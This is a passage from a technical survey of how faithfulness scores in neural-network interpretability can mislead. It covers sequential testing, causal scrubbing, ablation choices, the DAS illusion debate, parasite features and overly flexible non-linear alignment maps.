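Researchers usually check the score as they go, perhaps after 100 tests and again after 500, instead of fixing the number of tests in advance. They may stop when the score looks good. Each check is another chance to stop when the average is good only by chance, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of tests, that are all correct at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. Researchers can therefore stop whenever they like. The simplest construction divides the permitted error probability among all possible stopping points:

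$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These values add up to $\delta$, and we use $\delta_n$ in place of $\delta$ in Hoeffding's formula. This makes the interval wider. After 5,000 tests, the margin is 4.6 points instead of 1.9.

Asiaee gets narrower intervals from a method based on betting. For each possible value of $\theta$, a hypothetical gambler starts with \$1 and bets that the true value is different. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching \$20. The interval therefore excludes every value against which the gambler has reached \$20. When the scores vary little, it excludes false values after fewer tests. In one case, this method needed 64 tests to establish that a score was at least 0.90, while the Hoeffding sequence needed 1,141. Asiaee also simulated an evaluator who checked after every ten tests and stopped as soon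 as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals still contained the true score in 96.6% of 500 runs.

Researchers who find a failure often look for more like it, which makes failures too common in the sample. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each test by its probability under $\Pi$ divided by the probability with which the researcher chose it. The weighted average still estimates $\theta$, but focusing on earlier failures didn't reduce the number of tests needed in Asiaee's experiments. Plain random sampling needed a median of 88 tests to show that a poor score was below 0.70, compared with 118 for focused sampling. To show that a good score was above 0.90, random sampling needed 1,217 tests, compared with 3,800 for focused sampling.

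### Picking the best of many explanations

Suppose we test 100 explanations on 500 pairs each, and every one has a true IIA of 80%. By luck alone, the best will score about 84% or 85%. Publishing that score with an ordinary confidence interval would exaggerate how good the explanation is.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. For 100 candidates, we use $\delta = 0.0005$ instead of 0.05, which widens the Hoeffding margin from 6.1 to 9.1 points. We then have 95% confidence that all 100 intervals are correct, including the one for whichever explanation we pick. Scoring the chosen explanation on held-out pairs also works.

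When comparing two explanations, it helps to run both on the same inputs and interventions and average the differences in their scores, because the differences often vary less than the scores themselves. Asiaee estimated a difference of 3.3 points between two simplified networks. The Hoeffding margin was 6.7 points, too wide to tell which network was better, but the betting margin was 1.6 points, which was narrow enough.

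Narrow intervals make us more certain about the score, but not necessarily about the mechanism. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a quantity from identifying whether an explanation captures the right causal structure, and the method addresses only estimation.

### The same explanation under mild and strong swaps

A confidence interval also applies only to the chosen inputs and interventions. Asiaee shows how much this matters with the digit-recognition network mentioned earlier, which is over 98% accurate and has 512 units in its second hidden layer. Asiaee built simplified versions of the network that keep only some of these units, and treated each as an explanation of the full network.

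Each test uses two images. Both networks process the first, but every unit that the simplified network keeps has a fixed chance of taking its value from the second. The score is the share of tests in which the two networks recognize the same digit. The "merged" versions below use the remaining units to approximate the removed ones. The "most variable" versions keep the units whose activations vary most, and the "random" version keeps units at random.

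| Simplified network | Units kept | Score with a 50% chance of swapping | Score with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 64 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Merged | 128 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Merged | 256 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Most variable | 64 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Most variable | 128 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Most variable | 256 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Random | 256 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

No simplified network scores above 0.69 under strong swaps, but the same networks score up to 0.99 under mild ones. Rankings can change too. With 256 units, keeping the most variable ones is clearly better than merging when swaps are strong, but the two methods are almost tied when swaps are mild.

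If each unit has a 10% chance of being swapped, about 26 of 256 units change and the rest come from the first image, so the score probably still reflects mostly how often the two networks agree on ordinary images. A 50% chance is a harder test of whether the units play the same role in both networks. But it also mixes two images into a state that may not arise from any real image, and a failure there may matter less for how the network normally behaves.

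The choice of similarity function matters more under strong swaps. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, including weak and strong ones. We can't compare one paper's score with another's without knowing how often values were swapped and where they came from.

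## How the kind of intervention changes the score

The result of an intervention depends on which values we overwrite and what we replace them with. Suppose one component of a network outputs 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural, and later layers only work properly if they receive a value near 10. To test whether the network uses this component to choose between "is" and "are", we could overwrite its output in four ways.

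| Method | New value | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | removes singular or plural, but also the usual level of about 10 |
| Mean ablation | 10 | removes only singular or plural, but the network never produces a 10 itself |
| Noise | unpredictable | may damage later layers |
| Copying from another input | 9 or 11 | supplies the other sentence's singular or plural |

If the network fails after zero ablation, the reason may only be that later layers received a value they can't handle. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) therefore recommends replacing the component's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input. The replacement stays within the component's usual range but does not depend on the current input. This fits what researchers usually mean when they call a component unimportant, which is that it carries no information relevant to the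 task, even if later layers rely on its usual range.

Researchers testing a circuit usually overwrite everything outside it and predict that the output will stay the same. An interchange intervention allows a more specific prediction, because they copy a value from a chosen counterfactual input and predict a particular new output. This also tests what the copied value represents.

Researchers must also decide how much to overwrite. They can change a component's output for every later component that uses it, or for only one by overwriting a single connection. They can also copy the whole vector at a token position or only the part along a few directions.

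### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, designed causal scrubbing to make every replacement that a hypothesis permits at once. Suppose a network should output "true" if the first or second of three numbers is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is unimportant. For the input (5, 6, 7), we can take A's activation from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. We can take C's activation from any input.

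The method works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a random reference input.
2. For each component that the hypothesis calls important, draw a new input on which the matching variable of the causal model has the same value.
3. For all the unimportant components that feed into the same place, draw one random input and use their activations on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds into each important component, with its new input as the reference.
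5. Compute the output from these activations, and measure the loss against the correct answer for the original reference input.

The average loss over many runs measures how well the network performs when it can use only the information that the hypothesis mentions. For a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, the test of one hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. The hypothesis recovered 72% of the network's performance, where 100% corresponds to its normal loss and 0% to its loss when the correct answers are randomly shuffled. Less specific versions of the hypothesis recovered 84% and 88%.

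These percentages are hard to interpret. The 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22. Only 26% of the sequences were balanced, so always predicting a 26% chance of balance would give a lower loss, 0.57. The scrubbed network was confident and often wrong, which raises the loss sharply, but shuffling the answers raises it even more. One of the method's authors later commented that they didn't really know what such numbers mean.

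Errors can also cancel when the loss is averaged over inputs. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and a network gives the correct one a probability of 90% on half of its inputs and 50% on the other half. If scrubbing swaps these probabilities between the two halves, the average loss stays the same and the hypothesis scores 100%, although every prediction has changed. Comparing the distributions input by input detects the change and gives a JSS of 0.85.

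Cancellation inside the network is harder to detect. Suppose three components contribute $g(x)$, $g(x)$ and $-g(x)$ to the output, and the hypothesis includes only the first. Scrubbing takes the other two activations from the same random input $r$, so their contributions sum to $g(r) - g(r) = 0$. The scrubbed output matches the original on every input, so even comparing full distributions gives a perfect score.

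Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most. Here, the adversary could declare the second component important too, which would change the output to $2g(x) - g(r)$ and reveal the omission.

### Six choices in a circuit test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much such choices affect published scores. They described each circuit test in terms of six choices.

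| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | layers, attention heads, neurons |
| What to overwrite | components, connections, whole paths from input to output |
| New value | zero, mean, noise, a copy from another input |
| Token positions | all of them, or only those the hypothesis specifies |
| Direction | remove information from a normal run, or restore it in a run on an altered input |
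| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The main example was the circuit for the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovers 87% of the network's logit difference between the two names. To measure this, they overwrote the components outside the circuit with mean activations from sentences with three different names, and they treated each token position separately.

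Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different interventions. Overwriting connections instead of components raised the score substantially. Copying activations from single sentences instead of using mean activations lowered it, though the difference was not statistically significant for connections. Overwriting all token positions also lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, which means that the overwritten parts normally reduce the network's preference for the correct name. Others gave negative scores, which means that the circuit prefers the wrong name.

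Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as connections at particular token positions, so testing those connections at those positions matches their hypothesis better than the other tests do. The circuit's median score on that test was well over 100%.

The score also increased with the number of sentences used to calculate the means, and it was higher when the correct name came second in the sentence than when it came first.

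### Averaging percentages

Even with identical runs, the percentage depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's score by the network's. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 2 and the network's is 2.25, so the ratio of the averages is 89%. But the circuit recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, so the average of the ratios is 137.5%.

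Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. When Miller and colleagues averaged the ratios instead, the scores were substantially higher. The ratio becomes very large when the network hardly prefers either name, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Asiaee limits a similar ratio to between 0% and 100%, which would give 87.5% in this example. That prevents outliers from dominating the average but hides the circuit's overshoot on the second prompt.

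Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the network fairly well on average, but on many individual prompts it did not.

The intervention also changes the baseline score, which is the score when the whole network is overwritten. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that Pythia-2.8B, an open-weight model, uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they overwrote the whole network with mean activations, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete who played a different sport, accuracy fell to 0% because those activations contained the wrong answer.

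### When the correct circuit depends on the test

For a trained network, one circuit might still be correct, and some tests might just measure it badly. To check this, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers whose algorithm is known exactly, because a compiler called Tracr had translated a program into their weights. At each position in a text, one of these networks outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x".

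One attention head in this network receives information directly from the input, but uses only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every text of the same length, so replacing the connection's activations with those from another such text changes nothing, and the connection can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the positions and breaks the network, so the circuit must include the connection.

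An earlier study had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on such networks, and the methods seemed to fail. They copied activations or approximated the effect of copying them, but the study compared their results with the circuit that zero ablation requires. Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the circuit that copying requires, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

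They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until we specify the intervention and the metric. In the indirect object task, a circuit found with mean ablation only has to explain how the network chooses between names, while one found with zero ablation also has to explain how the network decides to output a name at all.

### Activating a dormant pathway

Copying only part of a vector can produce the predicted output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, demonstrates this with a network that outputs its input $x$ unchanged. It has three hidden values:

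$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

Let the original input be 1 and the counterfactual input 5. Copying $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1, and copying $h_3$ changes it to 5. But suppose we copy along the direction halfway between the first two, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two inputs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the hidden values become

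$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The variation in $h_1$ has activated $h_2$. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% even though neither value normally affects the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction that represents which of the two names comes first, searching both the residual stream at layer 8 and the hidden activations of that layer's MLP. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on its output.

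This table shows how much each intervention reduced the logit difference between the names. A reduction above 100% means that the other name has the higher logit on average. The last column leaves out the disconnected part of the direction, which is the part that can't affect the MLP's output or, for the residual stream, the part that the name-copying heads don't read.

| Location | Whole vector | Learned direction | Direction without disconnected part |
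|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, all three interventions have similar effects. In the MLP, intervening on the learned direction has a considerable effect, but copying the whole vector slightly strengthens the original answer. Most of the direction's effect depends on a part of it that the network ignores. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation because the test sentences had different names and templates from the training sentences.

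The MLP might instead contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel, like $g(x)$ and $-g(x)$ above. Makelov, Lange and Nanda say they can't rule this out. But DAS found an even stronger direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions exist whether or not the network has learned to use them.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that good explanations also fail the test in the last column. In the toy network, $h_3$ is the direction that really carries the input, but it has a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Copying along the remaining part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, changes the output only from 1 to 1.8.

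This calculation uses a remaining part with a length of about 0.45, but copying along a direction normally requires a length of 1. Rescaling it to 1 brings the output to 5, so $h_3$ passes the test, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the failure worse. The supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and the remaining part always lies along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and $h_3$ only 20%. We therefore can't use the toy network to check whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP doesn't have this problem, because many directions in it affect the output.

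Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and they take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that a large relative reduction in the logit difference can be trivial. If a network gives one of two names a probability of 50.5% and an intervention lowers this to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by half but the prediction stays the same. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had already argued that several components often share a task, and that three components with an effect of nearly 50% each would together reverse the prediction.

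A second experiment in the original paper changed GPT-2 XL's answers to factual prompts, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction need only represent "return this answer" and probably wouldn't work for other facts. This is a good reason not to treat the experiment as evidence about how the network stores facts, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda also warn against doing so.

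The two groups disagree less than a reader might expect from the word "illusion". When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the order of the names, they found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Neither group thinks that GPT-2 represents the order in the MLP. It also remains true, as the toy calculation showed, that a learned direction can have an IIA of 100% even if the network doesn't use it on ordinary inputs.

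Makelov, Lange and Nanda recommend searching in the residual stream, where earlier components can't bypass the intervention at that token position, and checking what later components read. In their entity-retrieval experiments, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the whole residual stream vector at the last token and didn't use a learned direction, so this particular problem doesn't affect their JSS of 0.95.

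### When a part has more effect than the whole

The direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole vector, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the counterfactual and the original vector, and let $w$ describe how strongly each entry affects the logit difference. If the effects are approximately linear, we can split the effect of the whole vector into the effect along the copied directions, the columns of $P$, and the effect of the rest:

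$$w^{\top}\Delta = w^{\top}PP^{\top}\Delta + w^{\top}(I - PP^{\top})\Delta$$

A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. By this approximation, the rest contributes about −17% of the whole effect in the residual stream and −55% in the MLP.

Tanyel and Ayvaz find that the main cause is the way DAS trains its directions. Its usual loss keeps falling as the target token becomes more probable, even after the effect exceeds that of copying everything. On movie reviews, intervening on a direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead removed most of the excess.

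Inside the networks, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole vector at most locations, including some where whole-vector copying had no significant effect. IIA can hide this excess because it depends only on the top answer. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) and two others already report whole-vector copying as a baseline. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose using it as the reference for every learned effect, because it involves no training.

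### Activations outside the normal range

In the toy network, copying along the illusory direction gave the hidden values (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, as with the value of $h_1$, but misleading if the unusual value activates a hidden pathway, as with $h_2$.

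In a real network, we usually don't know which of these has happened. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, a new unit becomes active only if its input exceeds the highest value that input reaches on any test prompt. The models behave normally on those prompts, but an intervention can activate the unit. Switching the unit off shows whether a successful intervention depended on it.

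Liu and Chen tested whether misleading interventions, those whose success depended on a planted pathway, can be identified by how far the resulting activation lies from natural ones at the place of the intervention. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", two common distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were below 0.5 because the misleading interventions tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than the other interventions did.

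Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention but kept every later neuron within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer. If much of the logit difference disappeared, the intervention had probably relied on unusual activity. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, no version of the test was reliable for all models and tasks.

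DAS readily used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their range, they supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons taking values outside their normal range. The rate was about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B on a subject-verb agreement task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented distributed alignment search (DAS) from using the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. The low rates are encouraging for ordinary interventions, but this check would miss pathways in which each neuron's value is normal and only the combination is unusual.

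## From a high score to the mechanism: mappings that are too flexible

Researchers usually report a faithfulness score to support a claim about how a network works. The step from the score to the claim needs four premises:

1. The causal model closely matches the network under interventions.
2. The match would not have appeared whatever the network did.
3. No rival explanation with a different structure matches as well.
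4. The tests cover the cases that the claim is about.

If all four are true, we have good reason to believe that the network uses the proposed mechanism.

The second premise may fail whenever researchers fit the alignment map to data, because a flexible enough map can create a match by itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets a few mild conditions. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, and some reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

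### Swapping along curves

Distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps the part of a vector that lies along a few straight directions. To swap along curves instead, we need an invertible function $\phi$ that translates an activation vector into a list of equally many new numbers. An intervention then has three steps:

1. Translate the vectors from the original and the counterfactual input with $\phi$.
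2. Replace some of the original input's numbers with those of the counterfactual input.
3. Translate the result back with $\phi^{-1}$ and run the remaining layers.

If $\phi$ changes nothing, this swaps individual neurons, and if $\phi$ is a rotation, it is ordinary DAS. For non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues used a RevNet, a neural network that can also run backwards. Widening its layers or adding more of them makes a RevNet more flexible.

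An invertible map can do harm, but only during a swap. Without a swap, translating a vector and then translating it back returns the same vector, so the map can't affect ordinary runs. A swap can create a combination of numbers that no input produces, and the map can translate that combination into any vector not already matched to another combination.

### Why every algorithm fits

The theorem has five assumptions:

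- We can list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes the later layers output it.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable gets a neuron of its own, in the right order, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
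- The network answers every ordinary input correctly.

Given these assumptions, some choice of $\phi$ makes the algorithm and the network agree under every interchange intervention. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail because some language models can't make every token in their vocabulary the most probable one, but Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work that found this to be rare in practice.

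We can illustrate the proof with the first section's network for adding three numbers, using the original input $(1, 2, 3)$ and the counterfactual input $(4, 5, 7)$. There are far more real numbers than inputs, so $\phi$ can give each input its own code and repeat it in every position. With two neurons, the original vector might become $(123, 123)$ and the counterfactual vector $(457, 457)$.

Swapping the first number gives $(457, 123)$. No input produces this pair, so we can choose which vector it translates back into. The pair also identifies both inputs, so we can work out what any algorithm predicts for this intervention. If the algorithm adds the first two numbers first, it predicts 12, and we choose a vector that makes the network output 12. If it adds the last two first, it predicts 13, and we choose a vector that makes the network output 13. There is always an unused vector to choose,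 because a tiny change to a vector leaves the network's top answer the same.

The network can therefore match both algorithms, each with a different map, whatever order it actually adds in. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the chosen vector into an answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, since building the map requires perfect knowledge of the network. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

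### Matching small untrained networks

To find out how much of this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues returned to the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons and tested three algorithms:

- Compute whether each pair matches, then compare the two results.
- Compute whether the left pair matches, then do the rest in one step.
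- Copy the first object, then do everything else in one step.

They trained each map on 1.28 million interventions and tested it on 10,000 new ones. With linear maps, the IIA of the first two algorithms was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the network stores these variables early and no longer holds them by the end. With a ten-layer RevNet, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were stored.

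The researchers also tested the first algorithm on networks with random weights. The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. During training, simpler maps gradually caught up.

The third algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which seems to contradict the theorem. Sutter and colleagues think the RevNet was too small to learn the complicated function the proof describes. It could not get above 55% even on the 1.28 million examples it was trained on, but when trained on only 1,000, it reached over 99% on those.

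The activations still contained the information about the first object, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations. But the network had moved the activations of some inputs very close together. In the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on which pairs match were about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs that disagreed. Before the first layer, they were only about twice as close. To recover the first object, the RevNet would have to magnify tiny differences.

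The failure therefore reflects a property of the network, which had nearly discarded the identity of the first object. But we can't tell from a score of 50% alone whether the network lacks a variable or the map is too weak to find it.

### Matching untrained language models

The second set of experiments used the indirect object task and Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The causal model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the translated numbers at the middle layer.

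Non-linear maps reached a perfect IIA on untrained models of all four sizes, although only the two largest models learned the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer RevNet had a near-perfect IIA at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA later in training. The IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

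A model that can't do the task can still score 100% on random pairs. A perfect score on every possible pair would require correct answers on ordinary inputs, because some pairs contain the same input twice. But random pairs almost never do, and whenever the two sentences differ, the map can correct the model's answer. Comparing a high IIA with the network's ordinary accuracy is therefore a useful check. If the IIA is higher, the map may have learned part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues note that even linear maps sometimes score higher than the model.

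The two smaller models matched the algorithm less well after training than before it. The researchers suggest that the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to access. They repeated the experiment on five separately trained versions of the largest model. For one version, they found no good map even though the model had learned the task, and they suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

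### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. The proof then fails, because we can't choose separately where a linear map sends each swapped combination.

Sutter and colleagues provide good evidence for this restriction by testing networks whose algorithm they had chosen. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ each say whether one of three pairs of objects matches. The formulas "($A$ and $B$) or ($B$ and $C$)" and "$B$ and ($A$ or $C$)" always give the same answer, but they have different intermediate variables. They trained one network to store the first formula's intermediate variables in its second layer, and another to store the second formula's variables in that layer. They then tested both formulas on both networks.

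| IIA at the second layer | Network trained on the first formula | Network trained on the second formula |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map, correct formula | about 100% | about 100% |
| Linear map, other formula | about 75% | about 65% |
| RevNet, either formula | near 100% | about 100% |

Unlike RevNets, linear maps identified the correct algorithm. But the researchers had made each network store its variables in specific neurons, which is ideal for a search with linear maps. A network that learns the task without this constraint may store them differently.

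When Sutter and colleagues let a network learn this task freely, the linear IIA for the first formula rose in the last two layers and then fell, while the IIA with RevNets stayed near-perfect. They suggest that the network first stored the variables in a simple form and later in a non-linear one. It might instead have stopped using them. In either case, a linear search would not find the variables, but a RevNet would still produce a match. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

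How serious the dilemma is for language models depends on how they store information. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wrote that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model. They do describe a non-linear example in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols, where a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its length encodes the symbol's place in the sequence. One reason they give for preferring linear maps is that later parts of a system can probably read linearly stored information easily.

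### Parasite features

Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider the absurd hypothesis that a language model uses the gender of a sentence's subject to choose between "is" and "are". They imagine adding a neuron that records gender but doesn't connect to anything later in the model. The model's behavior doesn't change, but a linear swap can make the hypothesis look true.

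Here is a version with made-up numbers. The first value is the useless gender neuron, which is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". The second is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and the model outputs "are" whenever it is positive. The original sentence begins "The man next to the counter" and the counterfactual one "The woman next to the counter", so their vectors are $(-3, -1)$ and $(3, -1)$. If we copy along the direction halfway between the two values, the result is

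$$(-3, -1) + \frac{6}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 2)$$

The second value is now positive, so the model outputs "are". The swap has turned a difference in gender into a change in number, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the swapped feature a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

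This resembles the dormant pathway in the previous section, but here the model uses the direction that controls the output all the time, so there may be no unusual activity to detect. The researchers report that DAS, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, found parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, even if the maps are linear.

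Two simple tests would reveal the flaw in the made-up example. Copying the whole vector gives $(3, -1)$, and the model still outputs "is". Copying from one sentence about a woman to another changes nothing, so the model again outputs "is", although the hypothesis predicts "are".

### Running the same search on a random network

We can test directly whether a match would have appeared anyway by looking for it in a network where it shouldn't exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running every interpretability method on a copy of the network with random weights, and treating a result as a discovery only if it clearly beats the result on the copy. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the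 emotions in the pictures.

The eight-layer RevNet fails this test on Pythia because it scores about 100% both before and after training. The linear map passes because its IIA rises with training from a low level to nearly 100%. On the task with two pairs of objects, less than 20 points of a RevNet's score would count as evidence about training under this test.

The comparison is fair only if the search on the random network is as thorough as the search on the trained one. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on the smallest untrained Pythia model, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then suddenly dropped. A researcher who stopped after 5,000 steps would have reported that the untrained model doesn't match the algorithm.

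*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this test a low bar. A parasite feature would probably pass it, because the false match relies on a direction that controls verb number, and the model learns that direction in training. The paper also suggests more specific comparisons, such as randomizing only one block of the network or using a partly trained version. A partly trained version may already control verb number, so it could be a harder test for parasite features.

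### Control tasks

Another option is to keep the trained network and test a hypothesis that should fail. Researchers developed control tasks of this kind for probes, which are small models that predict a property of the input from a network's activations. If a probe can also learn arbitrary labels, we learn little about the network from the probe's success on the real property. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues had already applied this idea to causal abstraction.

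To test an alignment map, we could make up an arbitrary intermediate variable, run the same search for it, and subtract its IIA from the real hypothesis's IIA. An unrestricted map would reach 100% on both, so the difference would be zero.

However, a control is informative only if its variable is about as easy to extract from the activations as the one in the real hypothesis. In the experiments with pairs of objects, the algorithm that copies the first object could have served as a control. It scored about 50%, so the RevNet would have looked suitably limited, even though RevNets reached over 80% for another algorithm on untrained networks.

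### Charging for complexity

Researchers could also accept non-linear maps but count their complexity against the explanation. The Pythia results give this idea some support, since the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as the model learned the task. A graph of IIA against map size would show this change, while the score of the largest map alone would not.

To compare hypotheses whose maps differ in complexity, we would need to know how much complexity a given gain in IIA is worth. Suppose one hypothesis reaches 93% with a linear map and another reaches 99% with a four-layer RevNet. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't determine which is better. Probing researchers have proposed several ways to make this trade-off, including measures of how concisely the data can be described using the probe. Sutter and colleagues say that the debate over this trade-off was never resolved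 and that the use of alignment maps has revived it.

### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and see it as a stronger version of an old problem in philosophy. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object runs almost any program if we may map the object's physical states to the program's states however we like. Philosophers hoped to avoid this by also requiring the object's states to have the right causes and effects. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if the map is unrestricted.

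They still accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, since such a map lets us control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. We usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after more training, and a contrived map gives us little reason to expect its predictions to hold in those cases.

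For example, suppose we explain how a child solves a task by saying that the child judges whether two shapes match, judges whether two faces match, and compares the two results. If the child uses this as a general method, it should also work for arrows pointing up or down, as long as the child can tell them apart. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was at best true of shapes and faces. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which causal variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model behaves on variants of a task.

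Testing on held-out data, the usual check for generalization, did not reveal that the maps were too flexible. The perfect scores on untrained Pythia models were measured on held-out sentences, but those sentences reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the results for the 410-million-parameter model changed.

| Map and test sentences | Untrained model | Trained model |
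|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, familiar names | near-perfect | near-perfect |
| Non-linear, new names | no match | perfect |
| Linear, familiar names | far from perfect | close to perfect |
| Linear, new names | no match | fairly high |

The researchers suggest that the match on the untrained model depends on the map having seen the same names in training. The trained model treats new names much like familiar ones, so a map for it can work on both. Testing on new names separates the two models even with non-linear maps, which limiting the map's complexity or using ordinary held-out data had not done.

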